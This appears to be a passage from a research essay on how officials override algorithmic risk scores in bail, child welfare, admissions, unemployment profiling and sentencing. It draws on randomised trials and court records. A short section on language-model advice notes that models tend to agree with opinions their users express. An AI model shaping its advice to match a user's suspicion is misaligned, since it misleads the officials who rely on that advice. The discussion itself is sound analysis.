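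Court staff numbered the cases in sequence, and the case number determined whether the judge saw the PSA, so the choice was effectively random. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40% of those enrolled.

| Judge's decision and PSA recommendation | PSA withheld (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
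|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge more lenient than PSA | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge harsher than PSA | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge overrode the recommendation in 24.5% of the cases where the PSA was shown. When the PSA was withheld, the judge's decision still differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases. Showing it therefore raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. In most of the cases that a court's records would show as acceptance, the judge would have made the same decision without seeing the recommendation.

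To find out whether the PSA improved decisions, the researchers had to define a correct decision. They counted a signature bond as correct if the person then behaved, and cash bail as correct if the person would have misbehaved on a signature bond. But when a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond.

Randomisation solves this problem for a comparison between the two groups. Let r be the unknown share of people who would misbehave on a signature bond. Because chance divided the cases, r is about the same in both groups. The researchers can observe the share of cases in which the judge gave a signature bond and the person misbehaved (A), and the share in which the judge gave one and the person behaved (B). Unnecessary cash bail makes up the rest of those who would have behaved, which is (1 − r) − B. The total error rate is therefore

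A + (1 − r) − B

When the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's, r cancels out. For example, if showing the PSA lowered A from 13% to 12% and raised B from 58% to 60%, errors would fall by three percentage points, whatever r was.

In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes, and their estimates were fairly precise. Seeing the PSA's recommendation also did not make the judge noticeably better at telling when to override it, either in cases where it recommended cash bail or in cases where it recommended a signature bond.

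Letting the PSA decide alone would probably have been worse. No defendants were in a PSA-only group, so the researchers could calculate only a range for its performance, but it would clearly have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. How much this matters depends on how harmful unnecessary cash bail is compared with giving a signature bond to someone who then fails to appear or commits a violent crime. For missed court dates, the data favoured the judge alone over the PSA alone if unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as the mistaken signature bond. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below these thresholds the comparison was inconclusive, and the data did not favour the PSA alone at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

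The researchers also looked for a rule that would tell the judge when to follow the PSA, using new crime as the outcome. The best rule they found was to follow it only for people with fairly high scores for missing court and for new crime who were also flagged for violence. By a cautious estimate, this rule would have reduced the error rate by 0.4 percentage points compared with never following the PSA. A legislature that made the score binding for that small group would have gained very little.

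A single judge made all the Dane County decisions, and may have been unusually good or unusually stubborn. The definition of a correct decision also leaves out factors that judges must consider under Wisconsin law, such as ties to the community. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a second randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, to compare judges alone, judges with the score and the score alone. The Utah researchers recorded all the information judges had when they decided, which makes it easier to separate good overrides from arbitrary ones. The small effect in Dane County is not unusual. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed the research on such tools and concluded that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

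### A score without the latest allegation

Child-protection workers in a large Colorado county appear to have benefited more from their score, although it left out the most important fact about each case. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied teams of about five social workers who had minutes to decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. Over 17 months from November 2020, they randomised 4,681 children by household. For one group, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. For the other group, the team saw no score. The team was free to decide either way.

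The software drew mostly on the family's past dealings with the agency. It did not use the new allegation, which the team had already heard when it looked up the score.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment. Access to the score reduced this index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.10 to almost zero. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from 0.17 per child to 0.13 (p = 0.068). The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance but not the index, and none of the six was individually significant at the 5% level. The evidence of a benefit is therefore promising but fragile. It is supported by one check, in which a temporary fault hid the score from teams that should have seen it and the children fared about as well as those in the control group.

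The workers achieved this without following the score. They investigated about the same share of reports with and without it, and in both groups they were hardly more likely to investigate high-scoring children than low-scoring ones. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score summarised the family's history and left them more time to consider what had changed. A supervisor who judged the tool by how often workers departed from it might have concluded that they ignored it.

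State law also required workers to depart from the score in some cases. They had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child had the lowest score, and they could not investigate a report that did not describe abuse or neglect, however long the family's history. For legal and practical reasons, Grimon and Mills could not run a group in which decisions followed the score alone, so they estimated how such a system would have performed. They also tested the effect of making investigation mandatory above a certain score. Workers who could consult the score probably did better than either alternative, but this conclusion depends on statistical modelling as well as the random assignment.

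The findings on race suggest that a score can sometimes weaken a stereotype. Among children with below-median scores, teams without access to the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, while teams with access investigated both groups at similar rates. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared may have had as few as 23. The gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others also shrank, though not by a statistically significant amount. An earlier version of the study reported a highly significant result, which the researchers traced to a software error and corrected.

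Several differences might explain why the score seems to have helped in Colorado but not in Dane County. The Colorado workers decided in teams, and their tool condensed a long family history that they would otherwise have had to look up. The judge's tool condensed a few facts about a criminal record. Neither trial varied these features, so a care authority can't tell which to copy.

### Two scores for the same applicant

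Two similar models can also give the same person different scores for no good reason. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences affect decisions at a highly selective American university. They trained two models to predict admission, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall but put 73% of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Admissions officers saw one model's score for each applicant, chosen at random.

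Where the models disagreed, showing the more favourable score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33, p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw had little effect on their decisions. Larger disagreements between the models had no consistent effect either.

That conclusion is reasonable but a little too reassuring. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.2 percentage points to a rise of about 1.1. Only about 4% of these applicants got in with the lower score, so the trial can't rule out that the higher score improved an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. The models' scores also usually differed by only a step or two on a ten-point scale, and an officer who ignores small differences may still follow a score that is badly wrong.

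The trial also had no measure of a correct decision, since universities pursue several aims when they choose a class. The score could have had no effect on an officer because she read the essays carefully or because she had stopped looking at it. A randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University gives some support to the first, more favourable explanation. Lee and colleagues report an estimate from that trial that advisers had plausibly used context the algorithm lacked to choose about two-thirds of their interventions.

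Even an accurate score may change what officials care about. Lee and colleagues cite laboratory work by Green and Chen, who found that risk scores can change how much weight people give to risk compared with other considerations. A home-care assessor who sees a score for the risk of falls may think less about loneliness. She could then predict falls more accurately but be worse at providing the care that the statute promises.

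### Advice from a language model

The officials in these trials saw a score, perhaps with a recommendation. A language model can give an official a written argument about the case. Few randomised trials have yet tested such advice on officials who decide real cases, so it is too early to say that the findings on scores also apply to it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model, Llama 3, as a replacement for the judge. They gave it the facts used for the PSA and asked it to choose between release and cash bail and explain its choice. It would have imposed unnecessary cash bail considerably more often than the judge did. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and had no police account of the arrest, so a newer model with the full file might do better. No judge read its explanations, so the test did not measure how they would have influenced a human decision.

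Written reasons from a language model could affect officials differently from a score. A judge can ignore a score without rebutting it, but an assessor may find it harder to dismiss a page of reasons that mentions the neighbour and the scorched pan, even if its conclusion is wrong. Selective adherence may also get worse, because language models tend to agree with opinions that their users express. An assessor who tells the model that she suspects exaggeration may receive a well-written case for level 1.

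Researchers could test both possibilities on closed cases by giving some assessors a recommendation as a number and others the same recommendation as an argument. The researchers would have to include some recommendations they knew to be wrong. Otherwise, if assessors usually agreed with the recommendations, the researchers could not tell whether they trusted good advice or could not recognise bad advice.

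### What the public wants from a human

People may want a human to have the last word whether or not this improves decisions. Horvath and co-authors studied this preference in the UK with a conjoint experiment (*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, 2023). Respondents compared invented systems for processing visa and parking permit applications. The systems' features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each one.

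More human involvement generally made respondents more willing to accept a system, but it had less effect on how fair they thought the system was. For parking permits, they preferred limited human input to substantial discretion. Being able to appeal and high accuracy each increased both acceptance and perceived fairness. Horvath and co-authors found little evidence that human involvement made people more tolerant of an inaccurate system.

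These respondents were judging descriptions, and none had just lost a visa or a home-care package. Their preferences also cannot show whether a human reviewer would make better decisions. Putting an assessor's name on every letter might increase public acceptance without changing the number of wrong care levels assigned.

*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 292 people chose between predictions from an algorithm and from another person. Only some participants could adjust the prediction they received. The power to adjust made people 7 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm, but it reduced the accuracy of the final answers. Participants were least likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate. These results are close to Green's worry that human oversight can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable.

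### Why the trials say little about withholding the power

Sele and Chugunova randomised the power to override, but their participants were not officials and could not observe an applicant's circumstances first-hand. In the Colorado, Dane County and admissions office trials, officials could override in every case, and the researchers varied only the information the officials saw. These field trials therefore measure the effect of giving a score to officials who already have discretion, but do not directly measure what an authority would lose by removing that discretion.

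The indirect evidence supports keeping the power to override for the tools in Dane County and Colorado. In both places, people appear to have done better than the score alone would have, and they had information that the software lacked, from the police account or the new allegation. An assessor who has visited the applicant's flat is in a similar position. These trials give much less reason to let an official depart from the score when she sees only the data on the screen.

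An authority could learn more about its own officials at little cost. In a random sample of cases, its assessors could record a level before seeing the score, then make their final decision. The authority would learn how often they changed their minds, and it could reassess the applicants' needs later to find out whether the changes were improvements. It could also test the power to override by letting some offices depart from the score while requiring others to refer doubtful cases to a specialist team. The law would have to permit offices to work under different rules, and applicants with urgent needs would need a quick way out of the trial.

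Judicial review is much harder to study with such experiments. The Dane County judge made the first decision on bail, as an assessor does on home care, rather than reviewing someone else's. Courts conducting judicial review decide whether a decision was lawful, so counting hospital visits or missed court dates would not show whether their ruling was correct.

Most trials also need a comparison group that the treatment does not affect. Lee and colleagues, for example, assume that the score shown for one applicant did not affect decisions about another. Court judgments often break this assumption because other officials are supposed to follow them. Researchers could randomly offer legal help to people who had been refused care and measure how many eventually received care. But if one of those people won a ruling that made the authority add a box for neighbours, applicants who had not been offered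 legal help would benefit too, and the trial would underestimate the ruling's effect.

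## Override records from systems in use

Public bodies that never run a trial still have records of what their officials did with each output. The override rate is the easiest figure to extract from these records, but it can't show whether the overrides were good decisions. Judging that requires working out what would have happened if the official had accepted the system's decision, which no record contains.

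If an assessor raises an applicant from level 2 to level 4 and the applicant has no falls that year, nobody learns whether the four hours of help a week at level 2 would have been enough. Bail records, including those in the Dane County study, have the same gap because nobody can observe how a detained person would have behaved after release. When a judge detains someone despite a recommendation to release, nobody can therefore use that person's behavior to check whether the override was a mistake.

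### Sixty-two bail judges and one algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) worked around this gap in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using 37,855 bail cases from a large mid-Atlantic US city. They published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the same main result.

The city's tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with a 6 on the new-arrest score. The 62 judges overrode its recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing, sometimes by setting bail that the defendant did not pay, and released 54% of the people it recommended detaining.

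These judges were legally required to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime, so the researchers had a fairly clear measure of a good decision. They still had to separate skill from leniency, because a judge may override the tool just to release more people. They therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they compared the misconduct rate among those people with the rate expected among the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

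If a judge and an algorithm release the same share of people, each extra release of someone who then misbehaves means detaining one more person who would have behaved. Whichever makes fewer mistakes of one kind therefore also makes fewer of the other, so their ranking does not depend on how much worse someone thinks one mistake is than the other.

The researchers estimated how the algorithm's choices would have turned out by using the duty roster, which in effect assigned judges at random to people arrested at the same time and place. Suppose three judges draw similar defendants. One releases 70% of them, and 12% of those released misbehave. The second releases 80%, of whom 13% misbehave, and the third releases 90%, of whom 14% misbehave. A line through these points reaches 15% at a release rate of 100%, so an estimated 15% of defendants would misbehave if the court released everybody. The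 researchers repeated this for the defendants at or below each risk score to estimate the algorithm's results at different release rates.

The estimate depended mainly on the roster. If the researchers had considered only the extremes, in which all the detained people would have behaved if released or all would have misbehaved, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

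Using the roster, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6 percentage points). On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, this means about two extra unsafe releases and two extra needless detentions per 100 cases.

The study also reports that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random. This finding is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. It depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved if released, compared with 15.9% of those the judges did release. The 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one point, so the gap could be due to chance.

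The main finding holds up better. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The share was at least 74% in every group they examined, whether grouped by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge.

These results seem to conflict with the Dane County trial, where the judge did better than the score alone. But that trial had only one judge, and much of the score's disadvantage came from recommending cash bail too often. A comparison at equal release rates would remove that part of the disadvantage. The mid-Atlantic judges also usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had less chance than a home-care assessor to notice something the software had missed.

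### What the better judges did differently

The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others did, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Experience, political affiliation, sex and race did not predict a judge's performance. Police work was the only background characteristic that did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

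The judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although these facts predicted misconduct poorly. They gave too little weight to warnings from pretrial staff, such as that a defendant posed a threat to a victim. They were 10 percentage points more likely to set cash bail, even though the report did not show what a defendant could afford. The better judges more often ordered supervision or addiction treatment.

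Weaker judges also overreacted to bad news. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate barely changed after such cases. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, addiction and financial resources, and less to demographic facts such as race. Judges' accounts of their own reasoning are weak evidence, but these fit the court records.

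A court could hardly restrict overrides to its best judges on this evidence. Performance persisted to some extent, since a judge who was one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases was on average 0.69 points worse in the second half. But the estimates for individual judges were too noisy to show reliably who was good. Forming a "high-skill" group at all required a generous test, which admitted any judge whose probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. A court could more easily teach all its judges which facts predict misconduct, or add those facts to the tool.

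### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

Since August 2016, a tool has shown child-abuse hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports to investigate. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, the screen marked the investigation as mandatory. Workers could still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

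The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros instead of the real values, so workers had seen scores that were too high or too low, although most were close to the correct ones. Because the correct scores could be calculated afterwards, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) could check in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* whether workers had treated the mistaken scores differently.

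Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. They investigated 66% of the reports that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, but 57% of those it had marked by mistake. The difference was larger where the tool understated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated families with understated scores then received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range. Workers had heard the call and could open the underlying records, which still contained the correct values.

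Most overrides of the mandatory label probably did not correct a mistake in it. Workers overrode 34% of all labels and 43% of the mistaken ones. Mistaken labels would account for most of the overrides only if they made up at least 40% of all labels, because 43% of 40% is about 17%, half of the 34%. That seems unlikely, because most displayed scores were nearly right. However, a correct label means only that the tool worked as its designers intended. Many families with high scores may not have needed an investigation that week, and workers who overrode a correct label may have recognised this.

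A follow-up analysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), is more cautious because the fault depended partly on the family's circumstances. Workers might therefore have reacted to something about these families rather than noticing that the score was wrong. After accounting for the type of allegation, the season and the individual worker, the analysis found that workers had a slight tendency to go along with mistaken mandatory labels. Such a label roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, although the estimate was too imprecise to meet the study's threshold for statistical significance.

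The Allegheny workers had to notice that a tool had broken down, while the bail judges could add value only by improving on one that worked. A care authority's assessors could catch most breakdowns and still make results worse by overriding the tool when it is working normally.

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of hotline decisions and interviewed the workers. If decisions had followed the score alone, the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points, but under the workers' decisions it was 9. The workers said they considered the family's whole situation and allowed for what they saw as the tool's weaknesses.

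Fogliato and colleagues also found smaller disparities than the algorithm alone would have produced, but no significant change from the period before the tool. Together, the studies suggest that the workers mainly prevented the tool from widening an existing gap. A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were more accurate, and Cheng and colleagues found mixed results on accuracy, depending on the measure. Only about a third of the mid-Atlantic judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm.

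### Poland's unemployment profiles

Polish job centres recorded far fewer overrides. In 2014 Poland began sorting registered unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015) examined the system in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a report for the Panoptykon Foundation, which campaigns on surveillance and digital rights.

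The software used registration details such as age, sex and disability, along with answers from an interview, to estimate a person's distance from the labour market and readiness to work. People in the first profile were supposed to need little more than job offers. Those in the second could get most kinds of support, including training. Those in the third, whom the system rated hardest to place, could use only a few programmes, and some job centres did not run them.

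The law treated the software as decision support. A clerk conducted the interview and could change the profile if it seemed wrong, but clerks did so in only about 0.6% of cases. According to the Panoptykon report and later accounts, this was because clerks had little time for each person, some worried about having to justify a change to their superiors, and some thought the computer was more objective than they were.

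An override rate this low limits how many errors the clerks can have corrected. If the software put 5% of people in the wrong profile, the clerks corrected at most 12% of those errors, even if every change they made was right. A high override rate sets no useful limit of this kind, since the overrides could be nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

The figure may still understate the clerks' influence, because they recorded the interview answers and could have slanted an answer to get the profile they wanted.

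Unemployed people had no ordinary way to appeal against their profiles. The Commissioner for Human Rights, Poland's ombudsman, challenged the scheme before the Constitutional Tribunal. In June 2018 the judges held that parliament had to specify in a statute what personal data the profiling used, and could not leave this to a minister's regulation. The government abolished the profiles in 2019.

The case ended the system but did not settle how much influence a clerk should have. Parliament could have copied the minister's list of data into a statute without giving clerks more time or less reason to fear their superiors. Requiring a statute still had some value for unemployed people, because members of parliament would have had to vote publicly on which facts about the unemployed could count.

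### Changing the recommendation

An agency can also change what officials do by altering the tool without changing their powers. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a program called the Risk Classification Assessment when it decides whether to detain people facing deportation. The program rates a person's danger to the public and risk of absconding. It could originally recommend detention or release, and officers could override the recommendation. In 2017 ICE removed the program's option to recommend release.

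The New York Civil Liberties Union later obtained records from the agency's New York office and sued. According to its figures, the office released about 47% of the people it rated as low risk between 2013 and mid-2017, but only about 3% in the following two years. In 2020 a federal judge in *Velesaca v. Decker* found that the office probably had a policy of detaining almost everyone, and issued a preliminary order against it. The government had also told officers in 2017 to enforce immigration law more strictly, so the change to the software may not explain the whole drop in releases.

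The alteration can raise the override rate even if officers' decisions stay the same. Suppose officers follow the tool's recommendations in 100 cases, releasing 40 people and detaining 60. Their override rate is zero. If the agency then makes the tool recommend detention for everyone, the same decisions produce an override rate of 40%. An inspector who compared the two years might wrongly conclude that the officers had become less willing to follow recommendations.

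When a tool can no longer recommend release, officers are unlikely to keep making the same decisions, because releasing someone now requires them to override the software and perhaps explain why. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency to bail judges made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. She thinks a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks for a particular decision. A judge who releases someone on a tool's advice can point to that advice if the person commits a crime. An officer whose tool cannot recommend release loses this protection.

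At the home-care authority, a statutory right to override therefore offers limited protection if managers can freely change what the software recommends. If managers lowered the computed level for everyone who lives alone, assessors could restore the old levels only one applicant at a time, and would have to give reasons for each.

### A limited stock of exceptions

Some authorities might prefer to let officials override decisions but limit how often. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides for a fixed period. Each day, two households need the same place in housing. The official policy gives it to the more vulnerable one, but the caseworker can override the policy when the other household would benefit more.

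Using an override today leaves one fewer for later, so she should use it only if today's gain is larger than what the override would be worth if she kept it. With τ days left and k overrides in hand, the smallest gain that justifies using one is

V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

where V is the total benefit she can expect from the remaining days if she uses her overrides as well as possible. Suppose two days remain and she has one override. On half of all days the policy already makes the better choice, and on the others an override gains either 2 or 10 units of welfare with equal probability. The override is worth 3 units if she saves it, which is half of the average gain of 6. She should therefore use it today for a gain of 10 but not for a gain of 2.

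Pokharel and colleagues prove, for many common distributions of gains, that if every possible gain doubled, the value of waiting would double too, and a perfect caseworker would override exactly as often as before. Even her override rate therefore doesn't measure how much good her overrides do. The rate depends on the shape of the distribution. She should save her overrides when a few cases offer very large gains, and use them earlier when the gains are fairly similar.

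Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when people had just moved out of it, and overrode less when places were full. Overrides were most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. These patterns look like rationing, but the researchers caution that staffing and intake schedules could also explain the timing. They inferred the baseline rule from past assignments, so the overrides they counted are departures from a reconstructed rule.

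The model assumes that the caseworker correctly judges how much a household would gain. If most officials resemble the weaker bail judges, a limit would still reduce the damage from their overrides, but it wouldn't make them save their overrides for the right people. A strict quota would also treat people unequally. The home-care applicant might get level 4 if she applied in April but be refused it in February because her assessor had used up the year's overrides. Under English law, refusing to consider her circumstances for that reason would probably fetter the assessor's discretion, unless the statute imposed the quota. A safer design would have a senior official review any overrides an assessor makes beyond the limit.

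### Which exceptions can become rules

An authority could try to write exceptions down instead of limiting them. Manchanda and colleagues studied magistrates' rulings in Harris County, not overrides of a tool, but their results suggest how much of the magistrates' discretion would fit into a short set of rules. Between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's cases had rulings that none of the good decision trees could reproduce.

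Some of these exceptions could become rules. For example, the county could obtain records of charges filed elsewhere and state in advance how they count. Where the data was wrong, someone needs to correct it. Only the rulings that depended on a particular detail from the hearing clearly require someone who can respond to the unexpected. The researchers examined only a sample of the unusual rulings, so it is uncertain how many belong in this last group.

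The remaining rulings may also follow rules less closely than they seem to. The magistrates refused release on a personal bond, which requires no cash bail, in 82.5% of the cases. A decision tree that always predicted refusal would therefore be 82.5% accurate overall, even though it would reflect nothing about how the magistrates reason.

Even a perfect set of trees would describe 21 different practices. The most important factors were generally age, earlier warrants and certain types of offence, but magistrates weighed them differently. When the researchers compared two of the magistrates on cases involving people aged 24 or younger, the two disagreed in 94% of them. To turn their practice into a rule, somebody would have to decide whether being young should count for or against release, and nobody can settle that from the court records.

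## What happened when the law made a recommendation more or less binding

In 1984 the US Congress created the Sentencing Commission so that a defendant's sentence would no longer depend on which judge heard the case. The Commission's guidelines bound federal judges for crimes committed after 1 November 1987, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. The guidelines are a rule-based calculation that people can do without software or a prediction. They still provide one of the closest tests of discretion against rules, because the work and the calculation stayed much the same when the result went from binding to advisory.

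### A sentencing range that stopped binding

A federal judge gives each crime one of 43 offence levels and each offender one of six criminal history categories, and a table turns the two into a sentencing range in months. Robbery starts at level 20, and an early guilty plea normally reduces that to 17. If the robber recently served a three-year sentence, he gets three history points, which put him in the second category, and his range is 27 to 33 months. Before 2005, a judge who wanted to sentence outside the range had to justify this to an appeal court, and she could consider the robber's age, education and work record only when choosing a sentence within the range.

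In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that binding ranges violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were raising sentences based on facts no jury had found. Judges still "must consult those Guidelines and take them into account when sentencing", but they need not follow them. Three rulings in 2007 loosened the guidelines further. Appeal courts may presume a sentence inside the range is reasonable, but may not presume one outside it is unreasonable. Judges may also depart from the range because they disagree with the Commission's policy, such as its much harsher treatment of crack cocaine than of powder cocaine.

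Many federal courthouses assign cases at random, so their judges should see similar defendants over time. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang 2013) used this random assignment to compare judges before and after Booker, with records of more than 600,000 defendants. Before Booker, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a defendant's prison sentence. After the 2007 rulings, such a judge added 5.3 months, roughly a tenth of the average sentence. The published version, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang 2014), also reports that differences between judges doubled. Judges appointed after Booker seemed less attached to the guidelines than colleagues who had worked under binding ranges.

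Differences between judges had shrunk when the guidelines came in. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), whose results Yang summarises, estimated that the expected difference between two judges' sentences fell from 17% (4.9 months) in 1986–87 to 11% (3.9 months) in 1988–93. The studies measured these differences differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. But because the differences shrank when the range became binding and grew when it stopped being binding, they are harder to attribute to an unrelated trend.

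Some of the growth may have come from prosecutors. Booker left in place the mandatory minimum sentences Congress had set for some crimes, and prosecutors choose whether to bring charges that carry them. Yang found that this choice seemed to depend on who the judge was. An apparent difference between two judges may therefore partly reflect prosecutors' charging decisions.

The change also varied from place to place. The U.S. Sentencing Commission studied judges in 30 cities and, Law360 reports, found that sentences became more varied in most of them after Booker but less varied in Oklahoma City. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* compared 873 judges in 159 courthouses between 2016 and 2020. In five courthouses, the judges' median sentences were more than 60 months apart, but in seven, TRAC found no difference. Some groups of judges therefore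 agree closely without a binding range, though TRAC's figures cover only the advisory period and so cannot show how much of the variation Booker caused.

### The dispute about race

Researchers agree much less about whether Booker made sentences more unequal by race. In 2010 the Sentencing Commission reported that the gap between Black and white defendants in otherwise similar cases had quadrupled after Booker and the later rulings. Yang (2015), in *Free at Last?*, found that the gap only doubled, growing by two months, or 4% of the average sentence. Starr and Rehavi (2013) found no evidence of an increase. Fischman and Schanzenbach, in *Racial Disparities Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, concluded that judges' discretion probably reduces racial disparities, and that mandatory minimums account for much of the disparity that others had blamed on discretion.

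Researchers disagree partly because they held different things constant. The Commission compared defendants who faced the same calculated range and the same mandatory minimum. Fischman and Schanzenbach object that Booker itself may have changed the ranges and minimums that defendants faced. If prosecutors responded to Booker by charging more Black defendants with crimes that carry a minimum, a comparison limited to people who faced a minimum would leave out that part of the effect. The Justice Roundtable's *USSC Report on Racial Disparity Is Flawed and Being Misused* (2018), a fact sheet from a campaign coalition, adds that some of the guidelines' rules were unsound and fell more heavily on Black defendants. Judges who followed such rules exactly would have produced a disparity without exercising any discretion.

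The researchers also looked at different periods. Starr and Rehavi followed cases from arrest to sentence and looked for a sudden change when the Court decided Booker. This separates the ruling's effect from slower trends, but it would miss an effect that built up over years. Yang compared the years before Booker with the years after it, up to 2010, which would capture a slow effect but also anything else that changed in the meantime. She found that the racial gap grew most once appeal courts had become more deferential, so both studies could be right about the period they examined. The increase in differences between judges is much better established than any change in the racial gap.

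### What carries over to software

A care authority that made its binding score advisory could expect its assessors' decisions to differ more from one another, and probably more still as it hired people who had never worked under the old rule. It should also watch anyone who still controls a binding part of the process, as prosecutors controlled mandatory minimums. If only a team leader can classify an applicant as terminally ill, for example, that classification may become the new way to get a particular result.

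An advisory number still influences decisions, even when it is wrong. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) that used mistakes in calculating recommended sentences. Recommendations that were accidentally too high or too low changed the sentences judges imposed. A faulty score could influence an assessor in the same way.

The comparison with software has limits, though. A judge can follow every step of a guidelines calculation, and a defence lawyer can challenge each one, whereas few assessors know how their software weighs an answer. The guidelines range also reflects what the Commission considers a suitable sentence, while a risk score is only a prediction of what a person will do, and somebody else has to decide how to act on it.

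### Kentucky's default

Kentucky has scored defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who Decides How Algorithms and Humans Interact in Judges' Decisions About Bail*. Under the formula in force from March 2011, a score of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. A law that took effect that June required judges to consider the risk level and, by default, to release people at low or moderate risk without making them pay first. Judges could override the default if they gave a reason. The Intercept (2020) reports that judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores.

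Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied the change, found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways", she told The Intercept. Even at first, the change had little effect on who left jail, partly because some defendants had always been able to pay bail. Missed court dates and new arrests also rose.

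According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the median Kentucky judge overrode the default of release without money bail in about two-thirds of the cases it covered. A law can change many decisions even if judges still override its default most of the time. For example, if judges had released 24% of these defendants without money bail before the law and 36% afterwards, such releases would have risen by half, but judges would still have overridden the default in 64% of cases.

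The gain may have faded for reasons other than habit. Kentucky replaced the scoring formula in July 2013 and that year began releasing some people without asking a judge, so judges were no longer deciding the same mix of cases with the same score. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* mentions later changes in the law that gave judges more leeway. If those legal changes contributed, part of the decline came from making the recommendation less binding.

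Albright estimates that the default made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Her estimate uses data from the first two years, before the new formula. She compared people at low or moderate risk, who got the default, with people at high risk, who did not. After June 2011, lenient decisions in the first group rose by 50% relative to the second. Not all of that rise can be attributed to the default, because the law also made judges look at a risk level that some had previously ignored.

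To separate the two effects, Albright looked at the boundary between scores of 5 and 6, where the label changes from low to moderate but the default stays the same. Before the law, judges already treated people on either side of this boundary differently enough to suggest that they were using the risk level in about 80% of cases. Most of the change after June 2011 therefore had to come from the default. She also examined people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges learned nothing new about them from the score, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points.

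Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Judges apparently took "moderate" to mean low risk when the defendant was white and high risk when the defendant was Black. Judges in counties with a larger white population also followed the default more often.

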